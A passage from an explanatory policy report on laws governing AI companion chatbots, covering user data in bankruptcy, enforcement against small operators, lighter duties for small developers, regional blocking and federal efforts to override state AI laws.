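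The subscription app's bankruptcy would attract far less attention. Anyone can download the original model, so the subscriber list and conversations might be the founders' most valuable assets. In Character.AI's case, officials appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the sale. If the founders sold their database without going bankrupt, no judge or ombudsman would normally review the deal, although privacy and consumer laws would still apply. Regularly deleting old conversations would protect users better than relying on a court to intervene.

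In the United States, bankruptcy usually doesn't cancel a person's government fines. A hobbyist could therefore owe a penalty for years, while the founders of a failed company might owe nothing personally.

### Who has been pursued so far

Most public action has targeted well-known companies such as Character Technologies and Luka, but regulators have also pursued some smaller AI businesses. San Francisco sued over fake-nude websites, and one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran another such site, £50,000 for lacking age checks. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over age checks for pornographic content.

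No public case is known against someone who runs a free persona website or shares a character file. This probably reflects enforcement priorities more than a legal exemption. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, according to KQED, so a case against it could protect far more people than one against a site with a few hundred visitors a week.

### Whether small developers should have lighter duties

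American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to SB 1119 because it thought annual risk assessments and independent audits would cost startups disproportionately more. The argument is sound for any cost that doesn't depend on the number of users. If legal advice, testing and paperwork cost $15,000 a year, that is about 3% of the subscription app's revenue but 0.003% for a company with $500 million in revenue. The same sum would pay for more than 40 years of the hobbyist's hosting.

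The legislature accepted much of this argument. The final law drops the requirement for annual risk assessments, lets one assessment cover several similar chatbots, and postpones audits for small operators.

The best argument for giving small and large developers equal duties is that a persona can be just as dangerous to a suicidal user when its developer has no money. A small company may also have fewer people checking conversations. If small operators were exempt from every duty, a larger company could try to divide its characters among several small companies.

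Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. Character.AI almost certainly made less than $500 million a year, so California's audit exemption would have applied to the best-known companion company in the United States. A user threshold, like the 100,000 monthly active users at which China requires a safety assessment, would have included the company. But counting users is difficult for a website without accounts, and almost impossible for a shared file.

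A better approach would require every operator to have an honest notice, a crisis response and safeguards against sexual conversations with children, and reserve audits and formal testing for services with many users. The basic duties cost much less than an audit and address the most serious harms.

Some developers will block a region to avoid its rules. S9051B doesn't apply if the user is physically outside New York, so the hobbyist could use visitors' IP addresses to block people in the state. This is inexpensive, but someone there can get around it with a virtual private network, which hides their location. The act doesn't expressly protect an operator who made a reasonable effort to block users in New York.

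Larger services have also used regional blocks. The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 because of the cost and privacy implications of the state's age-check law. Heavy duties can lead harmless services to close. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran about 300 small online forums, announced plans to close them before new British safety duties took effect, citing the risk of personal liability. A block or closure may protect some children, but it takes the service away from adults and may send users to a site that ignores the law.

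### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

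An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding state companion chatbot laws, and the task force is not known to have challenged any.

The order also called for legislation that would override state AI laws but exempt child safety laws. The exemption would cover most of SB 1119 and S9051B, but less of SB 243 and New York's article 47, which also apply to adults. For now, developers have to comply with each of the four laws once it takes effect.
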